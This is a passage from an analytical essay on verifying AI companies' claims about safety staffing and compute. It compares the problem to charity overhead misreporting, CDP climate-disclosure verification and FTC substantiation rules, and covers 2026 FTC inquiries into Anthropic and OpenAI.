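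Other research from the same period found that the problem was common. The business magazine CFO (2007) reported on a joint study by Indiana University's Center on Philanthropy and the Urban Institute, in which 37 percent of nonprofits that raised at least $50,000 claimed no fundraising costs. Nearly a fifth of those that raised more than $5 million made the same claim. Elizabeth Keating of Harvard and her colleagues checked charities' forms against the reports that professional fundraisers must file in some states. Of the charities that hired these fundraisers, 26 percent reported only what was left after the fundraiser took its cut, which hid the cost. Another 14 percent charged some of the cost to their programs.

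Not all of this was deliberate. Experts told CFO that most charities were making mistakes, and one accountant said the person she trained to keep the books was often the receptionist.

Charities can also improve their ratios while following the rules. The American Heart Association added printed material about quitting smoking and learning CPR to its fundraising walks, which let it count part of each walk's cost as program spending. From 2002 to 2005, its fundraising costs fell from 19.7 to 14.5 percent of spending, though CFO doesn't attribute the whole fall to this change. The material may well have helped people. An AI company could similarly add a few safety tests to a product training run and count part of the run as safety work.

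Charity raters were slow to respond. In January 2007, Charity Navigator still scored charities by an automated analysis of their own forms, which amounts to giving their claims full credit. Paul Light, a professor at New York University, told CFO that any nonprofit that couldn't make its form look better "just isn't trying very hard". In 2011, Charity Navigator added a separate score for accountability and transparency, which gave credit for independently audited accounts. In 2013, it joined the charity information service GuideStar and the Better Business Bureau's Wise Giving Alliance in an open letter that called overhead a poor measure of a charity's performance. They objected mainly that the overhead ratio measured the wrong thing, not that charities misreported it. AI raters could likewise give less weight to compute shares, however well companies prove them.

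Research by Yetman and her coauthors, still unpublished in 2024, also offers some evidence that donors punish charities less if they are open about a loss. Since 2008, charities have had to disclose thefts and similar losses on Form 990 and describe what happened. But about 5 percent of the charities that reported a loss had misunderstood the question and described events such as the sale of a building, and about 20 percent omitted the required explanation. Raters who reward companies for disclosing would therefore still have to read the disclosures.

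UT News' *Manager Pay Level Drives Misreporting of Nonprofit Financial Performance* (2020) describes research in which penalties on the manager deterred misreporting better at higher-paying nonprofits, while penalties on the organization worked better at lower-paying ones. If that holds for AI companies, which pay very well, a lower company grade may deter misreporting less than a personal penalty for the executive who approved the figure. However, a rater controls only the grade. Telfer School of Management's *Getting to the bottom of financial disclosure issues in the not-for-profit sector* reports an experiment with 189 nonprofit directors, who seemed less inclined to accept misreporting by managers when the organization's expense disclosures were more transparent. A detailed breakdown of safety compute might therefore make a company's own board more careful, even if few outsiders read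 it.

The comparison with AI companies fails in several ways. The law requires every large charity to file the same form, and many also have audited accounts, so Krishnan and colleagues could compare two versions of the same number. AI companies file no such form for safety staff or compute. The charity studies also covered many organizations, whereas the AI Safety Index covers nine companies, too few to reveal a pattern like the implausible zeros. And a charity depends on donors who may look at its ratio, while most people who pay for a chatbot probably never see the developer's safety score.

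### Climate ratings that reserve the top grade for verified figures

CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data from companies, combines full credit with corroboration. It grades companies from D- to A and says the grades depend solely on the data in each company's own response. To reach each level, a company must meet a minimum score and a set of essential criteria. A company that doesn't respond, or gives too little information, is labeled "Did not disclose" instead of getting a grade.

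The verification criteria apply only near the top of the rating scale. In its climate criteria, CDP (2024) distinguished Scope 1 emissions, which come from sources a company owns or controls; Scope 2 emissions, which come from producing the energy it buys; and Scope 3 emissions, which come from the rest of its supply chain and its products.

| Level | Scope 1 and Scope 2 | Scope 3 |
|---|---|---|
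| Up to B | No verification required | No verification required |
| Leadership (A- and A) | 95% of each verified by a third party | At least one category verified |
| A List | 100% of each verified by a third party | At least 70% of one category verified |

KPMG's *CDP releases 2026 questionnaires and deadlines* (2026) reports no new essential criteria for 2026 and only limited changes to existing ones. In 2025, 899 of the nearly 20,000 companies CDP scored earned its top grade, a place on the A List, though verification is only one of the requirements.

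CDP also defines what counts as verification. CDP's *Verification* lists dozens of accepted standards and requires an accredited outside provider. Standards such as ISO 14001 don't qualify because they certify a company's environmental management system without checking the resulting data. A rater of AI companies would need to make the same distinction, because an auditor could confirm that a company has a sound procedure for allocating compute without checking how much went to safety.

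Under this system, a company whose true figures would be expensive to verify can still earn a B. A strict corroboration rule would treat it like a company that reports nothing. But an exaggerated report can also earn a B, so the cap has to be low enough that companies gain nothing by lying. In the exposure example, unproved claims can get no more than 60 percent of the available credit.

Gelfand (2024), in *New Data on the Quality of ESG Audits Catches Regulators’ Attention*, describes a study by Brandon Gipper of Stanford and his colleagues, who collected about 4,000 environmental and social reports that 750 large American companies published from 2010 to 2020. The share of reports with outside verification rose from 16 to 46 percent. Many companies chose to prove their figures before any American law required it, but more than half still hadn't after a decade, which is roughly what the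 theory of costly proof predicts.

For the second study, Gipper, Fiona Sequeira and Shawn Shi built a model that predicts a company's emissions from its industry and production. They treated a smaller gap between the predicted and reported figures as a sign of better accounting. By this measure, verification improved the quality of Scope 1 figures by 26 percent and Scope 2 figures by 34 percent.

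The measure is imperfect, because an unusual company could report honestly and still be far from the model's prediction. But *Carbon Accounting Quality*, the paper on this second study, reports other results that make the finding more convincing. The improvement appeared only in the type of emissions that the outsider had checked, and more thorough checks had a stronger effect. Quality also rose within companies after three EU countries made verification mandatory, which makes it less likely that the improvement only reflected careful companies choosing to have their figures checked.

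Verified figures also tend to look worse. In *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting*, Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon (2024) studied 19,950 observations of emissions reported by listed companies from 2016 to 2021. After adjusting for factors such as industry, country and size, they found that companies with verified figures reported a carbon intensity 9.5 percent higher than companies without. They suggest that unverified companies may leave out emissions or choose favorable assumptions, though dirtier companies might also be more likely to seek verification. Gipper's group found that verification leads to fewer omissions, which supports the first explanation.

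The full-credit rule has a serious problem because it can favor companies that report less carefully. Suppose two AI companies each give safety 9 percent of their compute. One hires an auditor and reports 9 percent, while the other counts some doubtful projects and reports 10 percent. A rater who takes both figures at face value ranks the audited company second. Berg and colleagues warn that climate raters make the same mistake when they accept reported emissions as they stand.

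The researchers also compared verification with promises. Companies with verified emissions figures reduced their carbon intensity more than others in the following year, by 3.3 percent, but companies with ambitious emissions targets did not once the researchers took verification into account. One year is a short test, because the targets often have deadlines decades away. Still, verification predicted later reductions better than targets did, which is a reason to give more credit to an audited figure for last month than to a pledge for the next four years.

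Carbon accounting is easier to check than safety accounting. A company can estimate much of its direct emissions by multiplying the fuel it buys by a standard coefficient, and accredited firms already know how to check the result. Safety compute has no comparable standard, and so far there are only proposals for how to audit it. Gipper's method wouldn't transfer either, because nobody can predict from an AI company's size how much compute it should be using for safety. Emissions auditors look for sources that a company left out to lower its total, but safety auditors would have to question the items already listed, since a company that wants to report a higher safety share has a reason to add more.

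### Evidence before the claim

American advertising law takes an approach that none of the three scoring rules includes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, requires an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The agency set out this requirement in a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy and restated it in a 1984 policy statement. How much evidence a company needs depends on factors such as the kind of claim, the harm if it is false and the cost of getting the evidence. If the advertisement mentions a level of evidence, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least that much.

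The company doesn't have to publish its evidence, but it breaks the rule if it had none when it made the claim, even if the claim later turns out to be true. So the regulator can win a case without establishing whether the claim was true, which would be a great help with claims about safety resourcing. One of the insiders who spoke to Fortune in 2024 said that OpenAI had never set clear metrics for calculating the compute it had promised. If so, the company would have struggled to show a reasonable basis for any statement about how much of the pledge it had delivered. A dated budget or schedule might have been reasonable evidence for the original promise.

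A substantiation rule makes false claims more likely to be exposed. If the chance that someone will demand the company's records raises the risk of exposure from 20 to 40 percent, the expected penalty in the earlier example rises from 6 to 12, and a company no longer gains from a false claim even under full credit. An honest company only has to keep records, which is usually less of a burden than public proof. A rater could similarly ask companies to state in writing that they hold dated records of the numerator, denominator and period behind a figure. But unless the rater could demand those records, it would be relying on another unverified statement.

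The doctrine covers only factual claims, so it would not apply to a boast about taking safety seriously. Under the FTC's deception standard, a claim must also matter to consumers' decisions. A lawyer could argue that nobody subscribes to a chatbot because of its developer's compute budget. That argument would be weaker if a business customer had asked about safety staffing before signing a contract.

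### The 2026 inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC already applies deception law to AI marketing. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) describes the end of the agency's case against Growth Cave in January 2026 as part of a continuing focus on such marketing. Some of the FTC's earlier demands for information also covered what AI companies say about risk. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*, its requests to OpenAI in one investigation included all advertisements or public statements about its products' capabilities and all representations about their limitations or risks. In 2025, the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they use advertising and other statements to inform users about their products, including potential negative impacts.

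The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI began in the summer of 2026. It became public on September 30, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). On October 14, the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before possible litigation. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to say more about the inquiry (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

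The demands are not public, but *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with them, that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing and privacy policies. None of the reporting mentions safety staff or compute. The request for marketing materials could cover a statement about safety resources if a company had used one to promote its products, and investigators looking at safeguards might ask how many people maintain them. But there is no public evidence that the FTC has asked either company to substantiate a headcount or a compute share.

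A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day the FTC sent its demands. They allege that the company misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. This case also concerns what a company told the public, but about its product rather than its safety staffing, so the outcome would not show whether OpenAI's staffing claims were accurate.

Legal scrutiny may also make companies say less. In the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). If a company expects trouble from talking about safety at all, it has a reason to withhold even true claims. In the earlier example, an honest company gains 5 from an unproved claim under half credit, so an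 expected loss of 6 from speaking would keep it quiet, though it would still speak under full credit.
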